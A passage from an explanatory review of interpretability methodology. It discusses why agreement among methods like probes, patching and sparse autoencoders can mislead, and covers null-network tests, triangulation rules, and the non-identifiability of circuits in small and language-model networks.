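Now suppose that some artifact makes both methods report 10% of the false findings. If each method's overall error rate is still 20%, it must report one in nine of the remaining false findings for other reasons, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$. The chance that both methods report a false finding is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.111,$$

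compared with 0.04 when their errors are independent. Of 1,000 findings, both methods now report 128 true ones and 89 false ones, so agreement raises the chance from 50% to only 59%. Testing each method separately would not reveal the problem, because each one is as accurate as before.

Adding more methods that respond to the same artifact makes matters worse.

| Methods that all support the finding | Chance it is true, independent errors | Chance it is true, shared artifact |
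|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 59% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 45% |

Each method misses a fifth of true findings, so all five detect a true finding only about a third of the time. But the artifact triggers all five. Unanimous support is therefore suspicious, and five positive results are weaker evidence than one. Stegenga and Menon show that even when methods rely on different materials and theories, results that each support a hypothesis can support it less when taken together.

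These percentages are invented. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for methods applied to a large language model, but researchers know a lot about which assumptions the methods share.

### What the methods have in common

UMAP plots and probes can both show that information is present in a network, but neither can show that the network uses it. *Language Unalignability* (2026), which deals with concepts that differ across cultures, proposes measuring the gap between presence and use by taking a probe's accuracy above chance and subtracting the effect of intervening on the same information, after scaling both from 0 to 1. A large positive difference means that the information is easy to read but has little effect on the task. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because accuracy and causal effect are different quantities.

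Ablation and activation patching are also closely related. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) treats ablation as a special case of patching in which the replacement does not come from a particular input. Both methods can produce unnatural activations.

| Methods that agree | What they share | What their agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
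| UMAP plot and probe | They read activations only | The information is present |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | They use gradients of the same output | The output changes at a fairly steady rate between baseline and input |
| Attribution patching and activation patching | They use the same prompts, replacement values and output measure | The linear estimate is accurate |
| Ablation and activation patching | They can create unnatural activations | Replacing the component changes the output |
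| Probe and activation patching | They use the same prompts and labels | The information is present, and changing the activations affects the output |
| Activation patching and inspection of the weights | They rely on the researcher's idea of the component's role | The component affects the output, and its weights suit that role |

Agreement between a probe and a patching experiment is stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and a UMAP plot, because patching tests whether the activations affect the model's output and a probe does not. But the probe may read one direction in a layer's activations while the patch affects the output through another.

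Methods that use the same prompts can also all be misled by the same quirks in those prompts. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "cryptographic keys" feature rarely ranked first on newly generated sentences, so applying more methods to the original sentences might have produced more agreement about the wrong feature. Testing a finding on new inputs is therefore sometimes a better check than applying another method.

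Agreement can also be circular. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of finding a circuit with activation patching and then "confirming" it with path patching, a variant that restricts the patch to particular connections. The paper calls for at least two methods with different major assumptions, and treats a Jaccard index above 0.6 between them as strong agreement and one below 0.3 as a warning. The upper threshold is demanding, since even circuits from a single method, EAP-IG, fell short of it on average when Méloux and colleagues compared them across resampled data.

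Developers often test a new attribution method by comparing its scores with those of SHAP or another established method. A catalogue of evaluation techniques by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes this practice but cites a warning that it may pass on shared biases. A new method that corrected one of SHAP's errors would score worse on such a test than one that reproduced the error.

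### Schuster and Boge's two criteria

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) turns the requirements of sameness and difference into formal criteria for explanations of neural networks.

Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, compares methods that have the same goal. The methods should give the same explanation of the same prediction and different explanations of different predictions. Let $z_i$ be an input together with the network's output, $X(z_i)$ one method's explanation, and $\hat{X}(z_i)$ another's. A conversion $\phi$ makes the two explanations comparable, for instance by turning a list of scores into a heat map. With $d$ and $d'$ as measures of distance, the criterion requires

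$$d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat{X}(z_i))\big) < \varepsilon$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat{X}(z_j))\big) > \varepsilon' .$$

The other criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method separately. A method should explain similar predictions similarly and dissimilar predictions differently. A method that highlighted the center of every photograph would do the first but not the second. Schuster and Boge want every method to meet this criterion before researchers compare methods, because unreliable methods might agree by chance. They allow exceptions, since two different predictions may occasionally warrant the same explanation.

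Popular methods fail parts of these criteria. Schuster and Boge cite experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Shifting every input by a constant changed several kinds of map but not the network's prediction. In another case, nearly identical maps were given as explanations for two completely different predictions. Some methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

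Schuster and Boge's paper is purely conceptual, and they acknowledge that the evidence is one-sided. Failing the criteria is a reason to distrust an explanation, but nobody has yet measured how often explanations that pass are correct. Researchers must also choose the tolerances $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon'$ and $\gamma$ for each case.

Schuster and Boge extend both criteria to whole models, and suggest that comparing two models' output probabilities will usually be enough to tell how similar the models are. This raises a further difficulty for claims about mechanisms, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. A faithful method should then explain them differently, but under the criterion that difference would count against the method. Schuster and Boge do allow for measures that take architecture into account, but two networks with the same architecture can also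 work differently.

### A triangulation rule for multilingual circuits

Long proposes a rule for deciding whether to accept a circuit in a model that handles several languages. In his main example, a model translates sentences into French and must use a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. The inputs are the same sentence in English, German and Spanish, so they differ in wording but not in meaning. The output measure is how strongly the model favors the inclusive form.

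The rule has three parts:

- **Necessity:** Ablating the circuit must weaken the behavior by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency:** Copying the circuit's activations from a sentence that calls for a different form must shift the output in the predicted direction.
- **Invariance:** These effects must hold in every language. Copying activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language must leave the output nearly unchanged, and so must patching components that only register which language the input is in.

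A circuit's score is the share of these interventions that turn out as predicted, and Long requires a high score in each language separately. To set the passing mark, he would run the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random sets of components, and choose a mark that few placebos reach.

Long describes planned experiments and expected outcomes but reports no results. He also concedes that several redundant circuits could pass, so passing does not show that a circuit is the only one.

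"Triangulation" usually means changing the method while keeping the question fixed, as Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen use the term. Long's rule mostly changes the inputs instead. Its tests of necessity and sufficiency are both forms of patching, so unnatural activations could affect both. The placebo circuits offer some protection, because random circuits would tend to pass too if unnatural activations were enough to produce the predicted effects.

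Patching between languages adds another risk. Long uses a learned map to convert activations from one language into a form that fits the other, and a flexible map could itself create an effect. A trained direction did much the same in Makelov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small. To guard against this, Long limits how far the map can move the activations and tests it on new data.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report results from a similar test in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. They searched two of Google's Gemma models for sparse autoencoder features that start translation, and repeated the search in four settings that combined English, Chinese and Japanese in different ways. In each model, 22 features turned up in all four settings.

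They then intervened on each feature in 862 new examples, once doubling its activation and once setting it to zero, and measured translation quality with an automatic score called COMET. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features did both in all four settings. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The same feature had the expected effects in all 23 language settings Nguyen and colleagues tried.

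They also report that only one feature succeeded in Gemma 3, but that count depends on how large an effect has to be. Six other features had effects in the right direction in all four original settings, though the effects were mostly smaller. The result is clearer in Gemma 2, where four searches agreed on 22 features but interventions supported only one of them. The searches used different languages but the same procedure, so they could all select features that are active during translation without controlling it.

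### Can anyone verify independence?

In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. If researchers know that at least one of their models is true, then anything that all the models imply must be true. But if all the models are false, a shared implication may be false too, and if researchers don't know whether any of the models is true, their agreement is no evidence that the implication is true. Levins needed his method for models that were all simplifications, so it seems to fail in the cases it was meant for.

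A similar objection applies to interpretability. Agreement between two methods raised the chance of a true finding from 50% to 80% only because the methods rarely made the same mistake. Researchers can measure how often that happens only in cases where they already know the right answer, so without ground truth they cannot measure the independence that the argument from coincidence requires.

Some philosophers think that methods need not be fully independent for their agreement to count as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot feasibly have the kind of probabilistic independence that one prominent defense of robustness relies on. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* replies that robustness can still raise confidence a little without it, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The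 shared-artifact example partly supports this reply, since a second result raised the chance from 50% to 59%. But a third lowered it to 56%, so even small gains are not guaranteed.

Weisberg's own answer to Orzack and Sober is that researchers should find out *why* their models agree. He uses the example of a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predator. In the simplest model of the two populations, the ratio of predators to prey averages

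$$\frac{rb}{m},$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and the pest does relatively well. The same thing happens in models that limit the number of prey or the predators' appetite, although other predictions change. The models agree because they share a structure: the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The conclusion is therefore conditional. It applies to any population with that structure, other things being equal, and observation has to show which populations have it.

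Researchers can apply Weisberg's approach to interpretability by asking whether methods agree because of a property of the network or because of a shared assumption. Agreement supports the finding if it comes from a property of the network, but it provides little evidence about the network if it comes from a shared assumption, as with attribution patching and activation patching. Researchers still need evidence to decide which explanation is correct.

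Schupbach questions whether independence is the right requirement. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, he argues that the usual definitions of diversity based on independence miss the kind that matters. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, he instead proposes asking whether a new method can rule out a rival explanation that earlier results left open.

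*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) recounts Schupbach's main example. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Collisions with water molecules could explain the motion, but so could a sexual drive inherent in pollen. Observing the same motion in inorganic particles ruled out the sexual drive. Testing another hundred kinds of pollen would not have done so, however many observers agreed. For a new result to favor one explanation over another in this way, Schupbach requires that the two compete and that both account for the earlier results. The new result must also be very likely under the favored explanation and very unlikely under its rival.

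The name mover heads show how this works for circuits. Patching suggested that these heads affect GPT-2 Small's answer, but unnatural activations might have caused the effect. Attribution patching can't rule that out because it estimates the effect of the same patch. Inspecting the weights can help because it involves no patch. Wang and colleagues found that the heads' weights copy names, which we would have no particular reason to expect if the heads mattered only because patching disrupted the network.

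With the invented numbers, a finding has a 59% chance of being true after two methods that share an artifact agree on it. Agreement from a third method that shares the artifact lowers the chance to 56%, while agreement from an equally accurate method that the artifact cannot affect raises it to 85%.

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account works for experiments like these but doubts that it works for most comparisons of models, because agreement between models is a fact about the models and not about the world. Interpretability methods measure a real network, so they are closer to the experiments. The account still can't rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought of, and deciding whether a test rules out a known rival requires knowledge of how the methods fail. Some of that knowledge comes from the mathematics, such as the fact that UMAP never uses the output, but measuring how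 often methods fail together requires networks whose mechanisms are already known.

### Training a model to make explanations agree

Agreement is also weaker evidence when someone optimizes for it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small networks both to be accurate and to make two attribution methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, agree. A parameter $\lambda$ set the weight given to agreement during training.

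On a California housing dataset, the share of variable pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose for methods that the training had not targeted, going from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks became less accurate, though by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and they still outperformed linear models.

To check whether training for agreement had made the explanations meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random variables to the data. A sensible explanation should ignore these. On the electricity data, at least one random variable appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. If LIME had ranked the variables at random, the figure would have been over 98%. The explanations therefore still distinguished useful variables from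 noise, but the test did not measure whether they ranked the useful variables correctly.

Agreement may have improved partly because the networks became more like linear models, for which attribution methods give similar results. In that case the agreement could be legitimate, because the training had produced a network that is easier to explain. But linearity can't explain all of the improvement, because making networks more linear in another way, with a standard penalty on large weights, hardly increased agreement.

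Whatever the cause, agreement between the two methods no longer means what it did before training. Agreement is normally evidence because true findings are more likely to produce it than false ones. Training rewards agreement whether or not the scores are faithful, so it can reduce or remove that difference. In the extreme case, where the second method always repeats the first, two positive results would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance that the finding is true would stay at 50%. Explanations of the retrained network also don't settle which explanation of the original network was right. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable, although they think it may justify more trust in the explanations.

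Researchers can cause the same problem without retraining anything, by adjusting prompts or cutoffs until two methods match. Mechanistic Validity therefore recommends reporting the Jaccard index over a range of cutoffs, so readers can see whether the agreement depends on a single cutoff.

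## Can all the methods agree and still be wrong?

Methods can agree and still be wrong, even when researchers apply them correctly. They may all respond to something that an untrained network of the same design would also show, which makes the finding an artifact. Or the evidence may fit several incompatible explanations equally well, so the methods that support the researcher's explanation would support the others too. In that case the explanation is not identifiable. Artifacts are the easier problem because researchers can test for them.

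### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations.

A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of tests give a positive result when there is nothing to find, so 10,000 tests would produce around 500 false positives. The analysis of the salmon did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 for 10,000 tests.

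*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* retells this story and turns it into a check for interpretability methods. Researchers run their full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and see whether they still get an explanation. The paper's example is BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights in place of the trained ones. When this network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

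The correlations were weak, so correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may be real. A random network's activations still depend on the words in its input, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review. The probe can detect those words from the activations, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

*Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of failure that often go under the single name of fragility:

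- **Estimation error:** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification:** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, as when a linear probe looks for information that the network encodes nonlinearly.
- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
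- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** A researcher measures whether a probe can read a concept, for example, and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can address estimation error, and comparing a trained network with random ones reveals many mismatches.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

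In an early example from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that the saliency maps mentioned in the previous section can still look plausible after random weights replace the trained ones. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the network computes.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on four versions of each: the trained model, the model before training, and two versions with new random weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input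 vector each time it appeared.

They scored the features with the usual automated method. A larger language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether markings in other passages correctly showed where the feature was active. If the descriptions were useless, the judgments would be no better than chance.

The control scored near chance, as expected. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, especially at the larger sizes. A high score for a feature's description, such as the 96 out of 100 for GPT-2 Small's "cryptographic keys" feature, is therefore not evidence that training produced the feature.

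Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve structure in the input. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The feature directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so a sparse autoencoder may still recover it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They don't settle which effect matters more in language models.

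The features themselves were different, even though their scores were similar. In the largest model before training, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches or sports shoes. To measure this kind of simplicity, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, and some features were both active on many different tokens and easy to describe. The random networks' features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

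Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which can be high for features that only detect single words. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoders clearly did better on a trained one-layer language model and on trained chess models than on random versions of those models.

### How to test a finding against null networks

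A null model is a network or dataset that lacks the claimed mechanism and goes through the same analysis as the real one. *Dead Salmons* sets out a test that works for any method with a numerical score:

1. Choose a score before looking at the results, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit matches the full network.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Create $B$ null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights $B$ times.
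4. Run the whole method again on each null network, including any training of probes or search for circuits, and record the scores.
5. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

The numerator and denominator both include a 1 because the trained network counts as one of the $B+1$ networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, and its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below 0.05.

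Twenty null networks are therefore enough only if every one scores lower than the trained network. If one matches it, $p$ rises to $2/21$, or 0.095. With 100 null networks, $p$ stays below 0.05 even if four match it. Twenty are also enough for only one claim. A researcher who tests all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small and divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve needs a $p$ of at most $0.05/12$, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks.

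The test can considerably change how a probe's results are interpreted. When *Dead Salmons* applies it to sentiment in the trained BERT, probes on every layer do much better than guessing, but no layer differs significantly from 100 random versions of the network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random versions grows in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers score significantly higher than the random versions. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

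In another example, probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduce this to about 38% by the last layer. Trained layers do slightly better than random ones, and the difference is statistically clear by the last layer. The trained layers therefore add something, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would also credit them with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

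A low $p$ shows that the process that generated the null networks is unlikely to produce such a score, but not that the researcher's explanation is correct. The size of the difference and the choice of null network therefore matter too.

### Choosing a null model

Each null model preserves some properties of the real system and removes others. A finding that depends only on the preserved properties should appear in both the real system and the null model.

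| Null model | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, shuffled labels | All activations | A chance match between activations and labels |
| Random weights throughout | Inputs and architecture | A pattern that needs no training |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Inputs, architecture and embeddings | Information already in the embeddings |
| Network trained on another task | Architecture and general effects of training | A pattern that training on any task would produce |
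| Partly trained copy | Whatever the network learned early | A pattern that was already present at that stage |

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) show in *PHYSSAE* how much the choice matters. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which predict a quantity such as temperature at a given position and time and are trained to make their predictions satisfy a differential equation. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last hidden layer and looked for features whose activity followed physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. They calculated these quantities from independent solutions of the equations, because a quantity derived from the network's output would automatically correlate with its last layer.

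Shuffling was useless as a control. When Patil and colleagues randomly reassigned a quantity's values to different positions and times, the real match was always more than five standard deviations better than the shuffled ones. Most physical quantities vary smoothly, as do the activations of almost any such network, so the two can easily resemble each other. Shuffling turns the quantity into noise, which means the real match can be far better than the shuffled ones even if the network doesn't represent the quantity.

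They then used 20 null networks for each equation, five untrained and fifteen trained on other equations. A match passed if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null results. Only 13 of 25 quantities passed when measured with the best autoencoder feature, and 16 passed with a probe on the whole layer. Chance alone should produce about one pass in 25, so many of the matches reflect training on the particular equation, but all 25 would have passed the shuffling test.

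A network can learn its task well and still fail this test. The network for the heat equation had an error of 0.1%, yet none of its three quantities passed when judged by features. The solution is a smooth bump, which any of the networks could represent. Solutions with sharp changes are more informative. For the Burgers equation, whose solutions form shocks, a probe recovered the steepness with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.85, compared with 0.425 at the 95th percentile of the null networks.

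A researcher can also misinterpret a feature that passes the test. One network failed to solve its equation, which describes a wave moving at speed 30, but had a feature whose correlation with $x-30t$ was 0.96. This exceeded the null results and looked like evidence that the network followed the wave. But $x-30t$ depended almost entirely on time, because $x$ only ran from −1 to 1 while $30t$ ran from 0 to 30. After Patil and colleagues removed the effect of time, the correlation was −0.04.

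Their strongest evidence comes from five predictions that they recorded before training networks on three new equations. One was that probes would recover the separate terms of each equation much better from these networks than from null networks. Another, a negative control, was that the size of the solution would *not* stand out, because any network can represent it. All five predictions held. In one case the $R^2$ was 0.991, compared with 0.149 for the null networks. The same group developed the method and made the predictions, so an independent replication would still be useful.

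### Many circuits for one small network

Comparing a finding with null models can show that it depends on training, but several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all pass that test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so we can't tell from the network's outputs alone which steps it carries out.

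The researchers first listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. They swapped activations between inputs to search for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to particular units.

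The explanations are less different than the totals suggest. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and many interpretations may differ in only a single unit. But the two algorithms describe different computations, and both got a perfect score on the swapping test.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction stopped at about four operations.

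It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models, because nobody can list every circuit in one. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. In its small final part alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced that part's output.

### Why more agreement cannot decide

The OR network used earlier to compare methods shows why additional evidence may not help. In it, either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is enough to produce the full output, and $h_3$ has no effect. Each of the three units can be in or out of a circuit, so there are eight possible circuits. If a researcher sets every unit outside the circuit to zero, the six circuits that contain $h_1$ or $h_2$ all reproduce the correct output on both the clean and the corrupted input.

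A researcher who considers only the circuit $\{h_1\}$ will find that it passes. It will pass again with a different measure of the output, with more copies of the same inputs, and in another laboratory. All these results are correct, but the circuit $\{h_2\}$ would have produced them too.

The odds formula from the previous section makes this precise. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two explanations, and $E$ all the evidence so far:

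$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)} .$$

If both explanations predict the same result in every test, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them never change. A thousand successful tests can make it nearly certain that one of the two is right without showing which. This is true even if the methods are completely independent and never make an error.

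The difference matters when someone does something the tests did not cover. Suppose an engineer trusts the circuit $\{h_1\}$ and deletes $h_1$ to remove the behavior. The behavior remains because $h_2$ is still there.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs is a demanding test, but a flexible enough version of it can support almost any explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers match a network to a proposed algorithm. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the paper's proposed algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or second name, then outputs the other name.

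To test it, they must find where the network stores that record. They train a reversible map that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the record. They replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence, convert everything back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over subspace patching, normally uses only linear maps.

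Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof requires a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some set of activations.

This result is possible because, if every input has its own activations, those activations identify the input completely. The map can therefore act as an enormous lookup table, converting each combination of swapped coordinates into activations that happen to give the desired answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

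The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train one. Using a neural network of up to eight layers as the map, they reached 100% accuracy on the name task in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights that had never learned the task. Anyone who ran this test without a random network for comparison would have reported perfect causal evidence for a mechanism that does not exist.

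The maps worked on new sentences that reused names from training, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names. This suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names. Testing with new names is therefore a useful safeguard, because the usual held-out sentences would not have revealed the problem.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the model with 410 million weights, their accuracy followed the model's own ability during training and approached 100% only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small was also linear, and it worked mostly through a part of the activations that later layers normally ignore.

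### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because the features they find depend on how many features the researcher allows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. If larger autoencoders gradually completed a single true list of features, each would keep the smaller autoencoders' features and add more.

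Larger autoencoders found some features that smaller ones lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately when these extra features were active, so it had missed real information.

But larger autoencoders also merged features that the smaller ones kept separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder could use six features, one for each color and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose all feature directions have length 1, the color and shape directions are at right angles, and each is present with strength 1. The six-feature version then needs two active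 features, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. The nine-feature version needs one feature with activation $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training will therefore favor the combinations if there is room for them, even if the network treats color and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 Small by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore meaningful, but together they accounted for only 55% of the variation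 in the original directions, so they don't fully describe many of the features.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different feature directions. Patil and colleagues trained several on the same physics network with different random seeds and paired up their features as well as possible. The paired directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.255 for two sets of random directions. But the features' activity was much more stable. Each feature had a counterpart in the other autoencoders that was active at similar positions and times, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. The 512 features described a layer whose activity varied in only a few effective dimensions, so many different sets of directions could produce nearly the same pattern of activity.

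Sparse autoencoder features are therefore more than noise. In the physics networks, claims about where a feature is active had some support from other seeds, but there was almost none for the claim that its direction is a basic unit of the network. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher who does so can still say that GPT-2 Small distinguishes Einstein from other people, but whether "Einstein" is a single feature depends partly on the autoencoder.

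### Narrowing the set of explanations

Researchers can respond to non-identifiability by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by allowing only linear maps, simple probes or the smallest circuits. This helps when the methods are too flexible, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, but it relies on an assumption about the network that may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant information is linear, and acknowledge that otherwise nobody has a principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

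Preferring simpler circuits does not always leave a single candidate either. In the OR network, it reduces the six successful circuits to two, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$. The network treats these units identically, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other. It also excludes the circuit that contains both units, which is arguably the best description of the network.

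A better remedy in this case is an intervention for which the circuits predict different outputs. *Dead Salmons* demonstrates this on a nearly identical network. Denoising $h_1$, which means setting only that unit to 1 on the corrupted input, raises the output from 0 to 1. A circuit without $h_1$ holds that unit at zero, so it wrongly predicts 0. Denoising $h_2$ likewise eliminates the circuits without $h_2$. Only $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_1, h_2, h_3\}$ are left, and the simpler one is now the right choice because $h_3$ does nothing.

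As long as some candidate is exactly right about everything, adding tests of this kind can only shrink the set of successful explanations. But a researcher has to know which interventions will separate those explanations. Although that was easy with three units, a redundant pathway in a language model may operate only in some contexts, and finding an intervention that exposes it is itself a research problem. Denoising also puts the OR network into a state that neither input produces, so the result shows what would happen if one unit failed. Someone who only wants to describe the network's normal operation may not accept that as a reason to reject $\{h_1\}$.

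Another option is to question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If an explanation only has to predict and control a network's behavior, any explanation that does so is good enough. But the example of the engineer who deleted $h_1$ shows that explanations that make the same predictions may not work equally well for control, so a researcher who takes this view still has to test the explanation on the kind of change it is meant to guide.

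When neither restrictions nor interventions leave a single explanation, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of remaining explanations. For the OR network before the extra interventions, the accurate report is that either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is enough to produce the output. This is weaker than naming one circuit, but it is true, and it would have warned the engineer. The set can also support firm conclusions about what its members share. In this network, every successful circuit contains $h_1$ or $h_2$, and none needs $h_3$.

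Nobody can list every explanation of a large network that would pass a given set of tests. But researchers can search for a rival to their preferred explanation, and finding one that passes the same tests shows that the tests did not rule out every alternative. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that no rival exists, and its strength depends on how many alternatives the researchers tried.

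## Can models with known mechanisms supply the missing reference?

When researchers cannot check an explanation, they can still test the method that produced it by running it on a network whose mechanism they already know and counting the mistakes. This shows whether the method finds a mechanism that is there, whereas a test on a random network shows what it reports when there is nothing to find. If the method makes few mistakes, researchers can trust it somewhat more on networks nobody understands.

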